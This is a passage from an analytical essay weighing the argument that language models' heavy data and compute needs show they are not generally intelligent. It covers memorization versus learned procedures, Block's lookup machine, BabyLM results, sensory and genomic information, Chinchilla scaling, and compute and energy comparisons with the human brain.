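If she now learns a new job in the usual few months, few people would call her unintelligent because of her first two centuries. If every new job still takes her eight times as long as it takes anyone else, people would say that she knows a great deal but is slow to learn. Her past is the same in both cases, so the difference in judgment depends on how quickly she learns now.

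Intelligence may not even require lasting learning. Duffy compares language models to people with neurological deficits, such as the memory disorder Korsakoff's syndrome, and doesn't think that such deficits mean a person isn't generally intelligent. Someone who forgets a conversation by the next day can still reason well during it. This is a problem for the claim in *AI Learning Efficiency* that poor learning makes intelligence narrow, at least if "learning" means storing things permanently. The claim is more plausible if "learning" means working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, because a person who couldn't do that would be seriously limited.

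A person's past learning is a good guide to their future learning because the same brain does both. The connection is weaker for a language model because pretraining and in-context learning are different processes. Pretraining could be extremely inefficient while in-context learning is quick, or in-context learning could be quick only on tasks that resemble the training data. The amount of pretraining data doesn't show which is true.

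## Whether the models store answers or learn general procedures

The second premise of the argument from cost is that a learner that needs so much data must be accumulating patterns. But "patterns" covers at least three ways of getting an answer right. Suppose a model is asked for 36 + 59 and answers 95.

A language model that correctly answers "36 + 59" may have recalled the answer, because "36 + 59 = 95" appeared in its training data often enough for its parameters to store it. A model that can only recall answers will fail on any sum that wasn't in its training data.

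A model that correctly adds 36 and 59 may have combined rules of thumb. One rule might be that a number in the mid-thirties plus a number just under sixty is between 88 and 97. Another might be that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Only 95 satisfies both. Rules like these work for many sums the model has never seen, but they may not help with thirty-digit numbers.

When a model adds two numbers correctly, it may have recalled a stored answer, or it may have applied a general procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying the one, which works for numbers of any length.

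Researchers who trace the calculations inside language models have found models using rules of thumb and parallel circuits to add numbers. One model can also use recall, rules of thumb and general procedures, as people do. Most adults recall that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 70 × 83. The premise therefore supports the argument's conclusion only if recall and rules of thumb account for most of what the models can do.

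### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that works entirely by recall. The number of different series of sentences that someone could type in an hour is enormous but finite. In his thought experiment, a large team of programmers picks out every series that reads as a conversation in which one side always responds sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

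When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

This machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He also imagines a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other. Jones looks like a genius until someone finds out that he is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other board.

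Block accepts that Martians with mental processes very different from ours could be intelligent, and that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. He rules out only certain kinds of process, such as one in which every reply is stored before the conversation begins. His example therefore counts against language models only to the extent that they work in that way. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of the machine in his example, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

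### How big the table would have to be

Block considered the objection that nobody could build his machine. He took an old estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. There would then be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations of 100 such sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a table could keep up. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute, with five characters a word and one bit of information per character, which comes to about 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or about 100,000. If the machine can store S bits, the longest conversation it can handle is

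t = log₂ S ÷ 16.7 seconds.

Shieber first assumed that the machine filled the universe and stored one bit in every cube 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which he calls a gross overestimate. That gives about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, so the machine runs out of replies after 37 seconds. A universe ten times as old, and so ten times as large in his calculation, would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine reduces the 37 seconds to 27, and a stricter storage limit from quantum gravity research reduces the time to 18. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

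Block replies to objections about size that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. Maudlin, writing at Daily Nous, accepts that the machine's lookup table would be larger than the visible universe but agrees that this doesn't matter, because the example is about concepts.

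In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) grants that Block is right in principle. But a test can provide excellent evidence of intelligence without defining it. Shieber therefore adds the condition that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He argues that any machine that passes the test in the real world must meet this condition.

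He also shows that luck quickly becomes an implausible explanation as the number of test inputs grows. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible inputs, the probability that it handles more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The calculation doesn't apply to ordinary benchmarks, because their questions are not a random sample of everything someone could ask.

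Block had already considered a condition of this kind. He replied that anyone who adds it concedes his point, since it concerns what happens inside the machine. He also thought it might exclude people, because human thought may only postpone exponential growth. The first reply seems right, and it means that behaving well does not by definition make a machine intelligent. But the argument from resources is about existing machines, none of which can be a complete table of conversations.

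Block himself suggested that a real system could combine a few stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If the user mentioned their father, for example, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. But he is right that size can't settle that question, because a machine that combines recall with rules of thumb could be quite small.

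### How much of its training data a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the storage capacity of small language models by training them on random sequences of tokens. No general rule helps to predict random data, so a model can beat chance only by storing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits a token and 704 bits a sequence. The researchers then calculated how many fewer bits it would take to encode the same sequences using the trained model's predictions, and counted that saving as the amount the model had stored.

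This amount rose with the number of sequences, then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached a limit of about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Across models of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 0.45 terabytes. Comparing this with the training data requires an estimate of the information in each token. Shieber assumes one bit per character, which implies about 3.75 bits for a token of three quarters of a word. Morris and colleagues estimate around 7 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens, which is almost the same per token. Rounding up to 4 bits per token, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen 3 would carry 144 trillion bits, or 18 terabytes, which is 40 times what the trillion-parameter model could hold.

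| Model | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Training data at 4 bits per token | Data ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.0036 TB | 7.5 TB | about 2,100 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 0.45 TB | 18 TB | 40 |
| 1.6 trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.72 TB | 16.5 TB | 23 |

The capacity figures are extrapolations. The largest model trained on random data had 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times that size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the result from those small models with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which would reduce the trillion-parameter model's capacity to 0.25 terabytes.

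But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Developers commonly use 16 bits per parameter, so a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. Even if the model used every bit for storage, it could hold only a ninth of the 18 terabytes.

A model that size can't store all its training data, but it can store a lot of it. If a question and its answer compress to 100 bytes, 0.45 terabytes can hold 4.5 billion such pairs. So the storage limit doesn't show that a model worked out the answer to any particular exam question.

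Models are more likely to store text that is common. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text word for word when the model is larger, when the text appears more often in the data, and when the prompt includes more of the preceding text. Storing rarer facts seems to require a lot of capacity and training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata.

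Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with duplicates removed. With small datasets, the models stored individual passages. A model's predictions of new text got worse as the amount of data approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. One theory is that a model without enough room for every passage has to use what the passages have in common.

When trained on the largest datasets, the models completed passages from their training data only about as often as passages they had never seen. The researchers therefore attribute all of these models' successful completions to generalisation. A model can reproduce a sentence from its training data by predicting it well, without having stored it.

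This counts against the second premise. In a model of fixed size, more training data leaves less room to store each passage, so a huge dataset should make the model generalise more. But the experiments used small models and text without repetition, while text on the web is often repeated. The patterns that passages share may also be rules of thumb, so the result is better evidence against recall than for general procedures.

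### Which documents influence an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which training documents influenced particular answers. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, such as what (7 − 4) × 7 equals or what the slope of a line through two points is.

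The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of the model's answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. For each question, they ranked 5 million documents by influence. Measuring influence directly would mean removing a document from the training data, retraining the model and seeing what changes, which would be far too expensive for millions of documents.

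If a model had looked up its answer, documents containing that answer should rank near the top. The researchers searched the top 500 for each question, with these results:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in the sample, but in documents that ranked lower. High-ranking documents often showed how to do the calculation. A document with the method in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

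Documents also tended to have a similar influence on different questions of the same type. A web page explaining how to find a slope could contribute to the answers to many slope questions with different numbers, but the models mostly relied on different documents for each fact.

These results fit learned procedures much better than recall, but the procedures were narrow. The similarity in influence mostly disappeared between different types of reasoning question, so the models seem to have learned to calculate slopes and to do arithmetic as separate skills. The study doesn't show that they learned a general method of reasoning.

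The study by Ruis and colleagues also covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so the models could have got their answers from rare documents outside the sample. The researchers think this is unlikely for such simple sums, especially since the high-ranking documents were clearly relevant. They also tried control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly did not find the same pattern. They left out post-training data and chose types of problem that the models already got right at least 80 per cent of the time. They don't claim that models never retrieve answers.

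*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments that trained models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics. This improved the later training in several fields and at several model sizes. Abstract data doesn't contain facts about the world, so the models probably carried over a way of handling information. This shows that a model can learn useful procedures separately from facts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, in which, according to the paper, models learn knowledge and reasoning together and the two become entangled.

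### Questions the models may have seen before

Researchers normally test generalisation by keeping the test questions out of the training data. Ruis and colleagues point out that this is no longer practical with trillions of training tokens, and that many common benchmarks overlap heavily with pretraining data, a problem called contamination. Developers can look for matching runs of words, but this method can miss rephrased questions, which can still affect a model's score.

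In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can fix real software problems, and found that models had seen some of the problems in training. The models might have been able to solve those problems anyway, so the audit doesn't prove that they recalled the solutions, but a high score on the test can no longer rule out recall.

### Problems that nobody had solved

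Open mathematical problems largely avoid contamination, because a model can't have memorised a solution unless someone had already published one that everyone overlooked. Epoch AI's FrontierMath project has a set of 68 open problems from September 2026, known as Erdős problems after the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't think reports that language models have correctly proved some Erdős problems change the case against general intelligence. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that such results mainly come from quickly searching, recombining and repeatedly trying existing techniques, rather than from new or general strategies. They add that some Erdős problems have stayed open because they got little attention, not because they are especially deep.

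Both points are good reasons not to read too much into a count of solved problems. But recombining techniques takes more than recalling an answer, because a model that joins two known methods in a new proof has to choose methods that fit together and adapt them to a problem that neither was written for. Human mathematicians also rely heavily on known techniques, and few people conclude from this that they only reuse patterns. The second premise depends on the stronger claim that models can't reuse what they know when a problem is far from anything in their training data.

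The point about searching seems more damaging. If a system makes ten thousand attempts and a proof-checking program picks out the one that works, much of the success is due to the checker and the computing power. The proof is just as valid, but it is weaker evidence of a reliable procedure than a proof found at the first attempt. To judge such a result, readers need to know how many attempts the system made and how much help it had from people.

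Mathematics also suits language models unusually well, because its methods are well documented and a program can often check the work. A model that proves new theorems by adapting published techniques might still do badly at a task with few written examples, such as a game whose rules it has to discover by playing.

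## How the cost compares with that of a human mind

People usually support the first premise of the argument from cost by comparing how many words a model and a person have encountered. That comparison leaves out the senses, evolution and the size of the brain, and rough arithmetic is enough to estimate how much difference each makes.

### Words

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. A common estimate is 100 million by age 12 or 13. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million by age five. Several studies suggest that children of that age process syntax much as adults do.

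These figures are rough. A LessWrong post on the sample-efficiency gap cites an estimate that children under four hear a few million adult words a year. At that rate, a 12-year-old would have heard tens of millions. *AI Learning Efficiency* gets 105 million by age four, but only by assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which its author calls ludicrously high. Errors of this size barely affect the comparison with Qwen 3's training set, which contains 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words.

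| Person | Words met so far | Qwen 3's words ÷ the person's |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 50 million | 540,000 |
| 12- or 13-year-old | 100 million | 270,000 |
| Adult | 200 million | 135,000 |

Published ratios of a model's training data to a person's language exposure range from about ten thousand, in the LessWrong post, to nearly a million, from Patel. Patel's figure requires a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens, roughly four times the largest disclosed training set. The LessWrong figure is too low for current models, because even Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens are more than 100,000 times the number of words a 12-year-old has encountered. The best estimate for models with public token counts is 100,000 to 300,000.

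That ratio isn't a fair comparison, though, because Qwen 3 also learned contract law, many languages and how to write software, while the 12-year-old learned perhaps one or two languages. It would be fairer to compare how much data each needs to learn the same skill, or how skilled each becomes with the same amount of data.

### What a model learns from a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits how much text models are trained on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. They may go through the text about ten times, so a model in the larger track can process up to a billion words, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organisers allow some repetition because people can go on learning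 from memories of what they heard, but Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified treating repeated training as equivalent to learning from memories.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best model Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 per cent, and a majority vote of adults scores 96.

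A model trained on a child's share of words therefore scores a few points below an adult on ordinary English grammar. It does much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front rather than the first. Models trained on up to 100 million words barely beat chance on such questions, whatever text they were trained on. On a wider test of rare constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent.

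Those constructions are central to Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which holds that children hear too few examples to work out the rules of grammar without inborn constraints. Some linguists and psychologists have claimed that language models refute it. Bazin and colleagues reply that models provide evidence against it only when trained on far more text than any child hears, though the small models' failures don't prove Chomsky right either. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the first challenge, are more positive, concluding that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, but not yet in a way that is plausible for a human mind. The two assessments are compatible if "robust" refers to common constructions.

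The gap is wider outside grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. Some matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a grammar test, but all fell short of people on GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks. The paper also describes a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation.

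The organisers also found that models trained on this little data don't develop reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the internal circuits for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times as much language as a 12-year-old has encountered. Yet a 12-year-old can learn a card game from a spoken explanation. So the data gap is small for everyday grammar, at least 20-fold for learning a task from instructions, and unknown for most of what adults do at work.

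GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. A toddler would not learn to speak from an encyclopaedia, so Bazin and colleagues take the equal scores as a sign that children and models learn differently.

### The senses

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a child has taken in about 1,150 terabytes of visual data by age four, based on 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours. That is about 57 times the size of the text corpus he compared it with, which had 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes.

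The LessWrong post corrects several of these inputs. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so the post counts them as 1.2 eyes. Over 12 years, or about 200 million waking seconds, that gives

1 million fibres × 1.2 × 10 bits × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or 300 terabytes. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, contains 20 terabytes. On this count a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much information as a frontier text model, and hearing, touch and the sense of the body's position might double that.

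The result depends almost entirely on how many tokens a second of vision counts as. The post's figures amount to 12 million bits a second, equivalent to 3 million text tokens. At the 30 tokens that Villalobos and colleagues count for a second of video, the child has taken in only 6 billion visual tokens, and Qwen 3 is ahead again by a factor of 6,000. Patel puts all sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Much of what the eye sends to the brain is redundant, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next, but 30 tokens must also leave out a lot. Nobody knows how much of the signal a child's brain can learn from. Depending on the answer, counting sensory input either removes the data gap or leaves language models ahead by a factor of some hundreds to some thousands.

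Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher commenting on the LessWrong post, recalls that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. Yet people born blind, or who are deafblind, are just as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need a missing sense. Patel makes the same point, and adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading encounter far fewer than 200 million words.

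This is good evidence that people don't need an enormous stream of images to become intelligent, but weaker evidence that they could manage on words alone. A deafblind child still touches things, moves about and learns what happens as a result. Half a per cent of 300 terabytes is 1.5 terabytes, thousands of times the information in all the words a child hears.

Attempts to give small models some of this experience haven't helped so far. According to Choshen and colleagues, in 2025 no BabyLM entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned by interacting with a teacher model beat the best text-only models. However, there was only one image entry, and it had to use image data preprocessed by the organisers.

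### Experience before the task

People often cite driving as a skill that humans learn with little practice. Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours. Waymo's cars have driven around 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. But according to the LessWrong post, the teenager has already spent well over a decade learning how objects, people and roads behave.

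A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, Waymo's cars took nearly 7 million hours to drive their miles, and Tesla's took 330 million. If all of that driving counts as training, Waymo's cars have had roughly 75 times as many hours as the teenager, and Tesla's roughly 3,700 times as many. Counting the teenager's childhood therefore makes the gap much smaller but does not close it.

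A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much adults rely on what they already know. People finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers redrew the game so that ladders, monsters and keys were unrecognisable, players needed more than 20 minutes and moved almost at random. The same kind of change barely affected a machine learner in a smaller version of the game, because it had no prior knowledge of what such objects do.

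Byrnes accepts that the usual driving comparison is unfair, but says that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of a known algorithm could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience. That is still far more than 30 hours, and the larger version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer. Until someone tries it, Byrnes has the stronger argument, because he is describing what existing algorithms can do.

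### Evolution

Another reply is that evolution has already trained the human brain, so a newborn starts far ahead of a model with random parameters. If so, the genome must carry the results of that training. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four types and takes 2 bits to store, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is consistent with counting one byte per base pair.) A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,700 times as much.

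In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so it takes 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. Specifying 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome therefore can't list every connection and must instead contain rules for growing them. Zador nevertheless thinks that inborn structure explains most of what animals can do. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider can hunt without being taught, which would be impossible if they had to learn everything from experience.

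Besides rules for wiring, a genome could specify how connections change with experience, the brain's equivalent of a training algorithm. It could also specify what the brain treats as a reward, such as food, company or novelty. The choice of rewards can greatly affect how much data a learner needs. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, so programs that learned only from the score made almost no progress. Agent57, a program that also received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on that game and 56 others.

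Patel and *AI Learning Efficiency* both conclude from the size of the genome that evolution didn't supply a pretrained network, and they are surely right. But a small genome can still provide a large head start. At five characters a word and one bit a character, the 100 million words a child meets by age 12 contain about 63 megabytes of information. If only a tenth of the genome's capacity concerned the brain, the genome would still contribute more information than those words.

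Whether to count evolution as part of human learning is partly a question of consistency. Evolution produced a way of building brains that learn well, much as a company's researchers develop a way of training models. Anyone who excludes OpenAI's failed experiments when adding up what a model needed to learn should also exclude extinct species when doing the same for a child. The genome itself should be counted for the human, just as the network's design should be counted for the model.

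### The size of the brain

People might need so little data because the brain is larger than any known model, and larger models learn more from each token. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Guesses by Patel and in the LessWrong post put frontier models at 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times the size of such a model.

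The best-known formula relating size, data and performance comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error added by having a small model, and the third is the error added by having little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

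Suppose a developer has split a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best possible way. Training takes about 6ND operations, so adding 1 per cent to N means removing about 1 per cent from D. At the best split, a tiny shift in either direction leaves the error unchanged, which requires

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size penalty is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times the data penalty. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size penalty vanishes, and the developer can cut the data until the data penalty is 1.82 times what it was, at which point the total error is back where it started. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data falls by a factor of

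(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5.

An infinitely large model would thus need about an eighth of the data. Increasing the parameters 20-fold, to roughly the size of a brain, would cut the data needed by a factor of only 4.5. A corrected fit that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024 lowers the maximum saving to a factor of about 7. Developers usually train on more data than the best split between model size and data calls for, so a larger model could save them more. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the original constants give a maximum saving of a factor of about 12.

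Patel, who rounds the limit to 10, argues that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether", since they are thousands to millions of times more efficient. The formula does show that just making today's models bigger won't bring them close to human efficiency. But we can't infer much about brains from it, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with at most about 16 billion parameters and far more tokens than parameters. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that learns from 200 million words has nearly 400,000 synapses for every token.

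The formula also compares learners that reach the same error in predicting the next token, and people never get that low. By 2022, language models were already better than people at this task. A person who has read 200 million words has learned to do other things well, so people cannot be placed on the curve.

Equating synapses with parameters is also a guess. In one study, researchers needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron closely, which suggests that synapses do more than parameters. Byrnes replies that engineers need 22 parameters to describe a real transistor, even though it only switches on and off in a computer.

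### Getting more from the same text

The Chinchilla formula describes one way of training, and researchers have since found ways that need less data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens, close to what a person encounters by adulthood, but set no limit on compute. With standard methods, larger models and more passes through the text eventually made predictions worse, because the models fitted quirks of the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

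The researchers fixed this by raising weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger models were then always better. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions brought further gains. From the trend, the researchers estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to equal the best their methods could achieve. They also distilled eight models into one and kept 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging.

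Their results are another reason to distrust the formula so far outside the range where Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it. The size penalty fell with an exponent of 1.02, three times the Chinchilla value, and the lowest achievable error at infinite size depended on the training method. So size alone doesn't determine how much data a learner needs. But even their largest model had only seven parameters per token, far below the brain's ratio.

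Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger saving in data. Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on the same 100 million tokens, together matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. *q0* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, improves on a baseline that is already equally efficient. Such savings are hard to measure precisely because the reference models hardly improve between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, so a small drop in error in that range counts as a large saving.

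A tenfold saving, if it also held for the largest models, would reduce the ratio between Qwen 3 and a 12-year-old from 270,000 to 27,000. Multiplying this saving by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula would count some of the gain twice, since both come partly from using more parameters.

Some reported gains have also disappeared in later tests. The LessWrong post highlights a method that trains a model on moving patterns generated by simple random rules before training it on text. Its developers reported about 6 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced most of that gain, but it disappeared when the models were given better starting values. When the patterns had to share a fixed computing budget with ordinary text, including them never helped, even when the alternative was to train again on the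 same 100 million tokens of text.

Stern and colleagues did find a benefit when the patterns were used in addition to the text budget, at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, but it was gone by a billion. This fits the idea that a suitable starting structure matters most to a learner with little data, such as a child.

Outside language, machines can sometimes match people with the same amount of practice. EfficientZero V2 learns Atari games from scratch with about two hours of play each and beats the human score on 15 of 26. On *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000. It needs so little play because it builds an internal model of the game and practises inside it. Byrnes argues that this imagined practice should count too. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, played 40 million games, and he says that number would still matter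 if all but 100 of them had taken place "in its head".

### Computation and energy

If imagined practice counts, the brain's internal work should count too. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would probably be enough to match what a human brain does, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Eighteen years is 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, and the last column below compares the total FLOP over that time with Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4.

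| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 18 years (FLOP) | Grok 4 ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 88,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 880 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 9 |

Models trained with less compute come much closer to the human figure. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about six times as much computation as the middle estimate for an 18-year-old's brain, and training Kimi K2.5 took about ten times as much. If the top of Carlsmith's range is right, the brain has done more computation than went into either model. The first premise is therefore much weaker for computation than for words.

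On the middle estimate, a brain does about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations for each word a person meets, while DeepSeek-V3's training used about 3 × 10¹¹ per word. Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, but the difference is 10,000-fold, so people could still be learning more from each word by thinking about it harder. The LessWrong post predicts that machines will also come to use more computing on each piece of data.

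Counting evolution would reverse the comparison. Ajeya Cotra, also in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, estimated that all nervous systems throughout evolution performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which equals about 200 trillion Grok 4 training runs. Nearly all of that computation left no trace in the human genome, so the figure reflects how long a blind search took and is a poor guide to what a child needs in order to learn.

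In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered concerns about AI's energy use by pointing out that training a human also takes energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. The whole body uses about five times as much, or 17.5 megawatt-hours. If each chip used to train Grok 4 did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drew a kilowatt, including cooling, the training run would have taken about 350,000 megawatt-hours. That is as much as 100,000 brains or 20,000 whole bodies use in 20 years. Altman is right that training a human takes energy, but on these figures the comparison doesn't favour the model unless its energy is divided among a great many users.

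Much of that difference comes from the hardware rather than from how well each learns, because the brain, at the middle estimate, does about 125 times as many operations per joule as the chips in this example.

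## What it takes to teach a trained model something new

One objection to comparing a newborn child with an untrained model is that evolution has already shaped the child's brain. A fairer comparison is how much training an educated adult and a trained model each need to learn one more skill. If the model still needs far more, we can't put the difference down to the model catching up with evolution, because pretraining was supposed to have done that.

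### A hundred professors

Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a pretrained model needs at least hundreds of experts to learn each skill, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. One of his examples is polishing a Word document, because data suppliers advertise for specialists to do it. If people learned this way, they would need a couple of decades of courses, with hundreds of professors and millions of practice tasks.

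Counting experts rather than their hours can make the gap look larger. If 300 specialists each spend 20 hours on a skill, they spend 6,000 hours in total, or three working years. A four-year degree with 15 hours of classes a week for 30 weeks a year includes 1,800 hours of teaching, though other students share them. So for a profession such as law, a model might need only a few times as much expert attention as a student. But an office worker can learn to tidy up a Word document in a few days at most, so 6,000 hours would be far more than a person needs for that skill.

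Patel also uses what developers buy to infer what the models need, but many of the purchased examples may add only a little reliability. To find out how many examples the skill itself takes, the company would have to train the same model on a tenth of them and measure the difference, because job advertisements don't contain that information.

### Many attempts at the same task

A student might try a textbook problem once or twice. Patel says a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, although the few public figures are mostly lower. The GLM-5 team reported 32, for example, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128.

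A model learns nothing from a group of attempts if all of them fail, so developers need many attempts at each task. If the model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 48 per cent for 32 attempts and 92 per cent for 128.

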